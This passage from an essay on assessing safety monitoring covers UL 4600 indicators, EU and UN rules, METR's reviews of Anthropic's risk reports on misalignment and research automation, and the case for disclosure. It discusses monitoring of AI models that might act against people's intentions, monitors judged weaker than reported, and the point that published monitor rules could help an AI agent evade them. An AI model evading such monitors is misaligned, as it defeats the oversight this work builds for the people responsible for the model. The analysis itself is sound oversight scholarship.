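The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are especially useful to an assessor. Each is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. Suppose the claim is that the planner receives a position more than 200 milliseconds old in fewer than one in 100,000 cycles. If the measured rate is higher, the claim is false, even if the car has never come close to hitting anyone. In the imaginary car, this indicator would have failed on the first day. The operator chooses the threshold, so the assessor has to check that it is not so loose that the indicator could never fail.

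Hawkins and colleagues wrote the SACE guidance partly for assessors. Their model safety argument marks places where a developer must present evidence and also justify confidence in it. The same approach works for monitoring, where an operator who reports a detection rate should also have to justify the choice of planted faults.

Article 72 is unusually relevant to hidden dependencies because it requires the provider, where relevant, to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for some systems until August 2028. An assessor should therefore check which date applies to the system. Article 72 does not apply directly to cars, which come under separate EU rules on vehicle approval.

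The UN rules are expanding beyond lane keeping. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which includes in-service monitoring and reporting. Countries decide which UN regulations to apply, and the United States is not a party to the agreement behind Regulation 157, so that regulation doesn't bind Waymo in Austin.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

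An outsider may see an operator's account of its own monitoring differently from the operator. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. An appendix describes how the company monitors its internal use of the models, how it evaluated its automated monitors, and what limitations they have.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

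METR had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. METR's reason for judging the risk low also won't hold if the models become more capable, and the argument would then depend more on the monitoring.

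METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's previous risk report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion, partly because of later evidence from elsewhere, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error was small, but an outsider could not have found it from the summary alone.

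In November, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it learned. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Some of the withheld material mattered. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version added that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

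### How much outsiders should see

One argument for wider disclosure is that outside evaluators' judgements need checking too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and companies can get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Published evidence also lets companies learn from each other's methods and brings in scientists who gain less from fast development. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. The report on that investigation described the methods but left out the prompts.

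Disclosure can also improve the operator's own work. Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search because it was preparing records for METR.

Operators have reasons to withhold information. Anthropic told METR that it redacted confidential information because it could help other AI developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason isn't purely commercial if faster development elsewhere would be dangerous, but outsiders can't judge how much harm publishing the redacted details would do.

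Publishing a monitor's exact rules could also help an attacker, or an AI agent, evade it. Traces contain private messages. People can also misread raw counts, as some did with Waymo's stops during the blackout.

These objections are weaker against publishing the results of monitor tests. An operator can disclose that its programme caught 41 of 50 planted faults, what kinds of fault they were and how many of each it missed, without publishing its detection rules or any customer's messages. An assessor could see the rest in confidence. The risk that readers will misread the counts is a reason to publish them with definitions, durations and the number of vehicles or tasks involved.

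The assessor should agree on disclosure terms before starting. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers therefore knew which conclusions they had to take on trust because they could not see the evidence.
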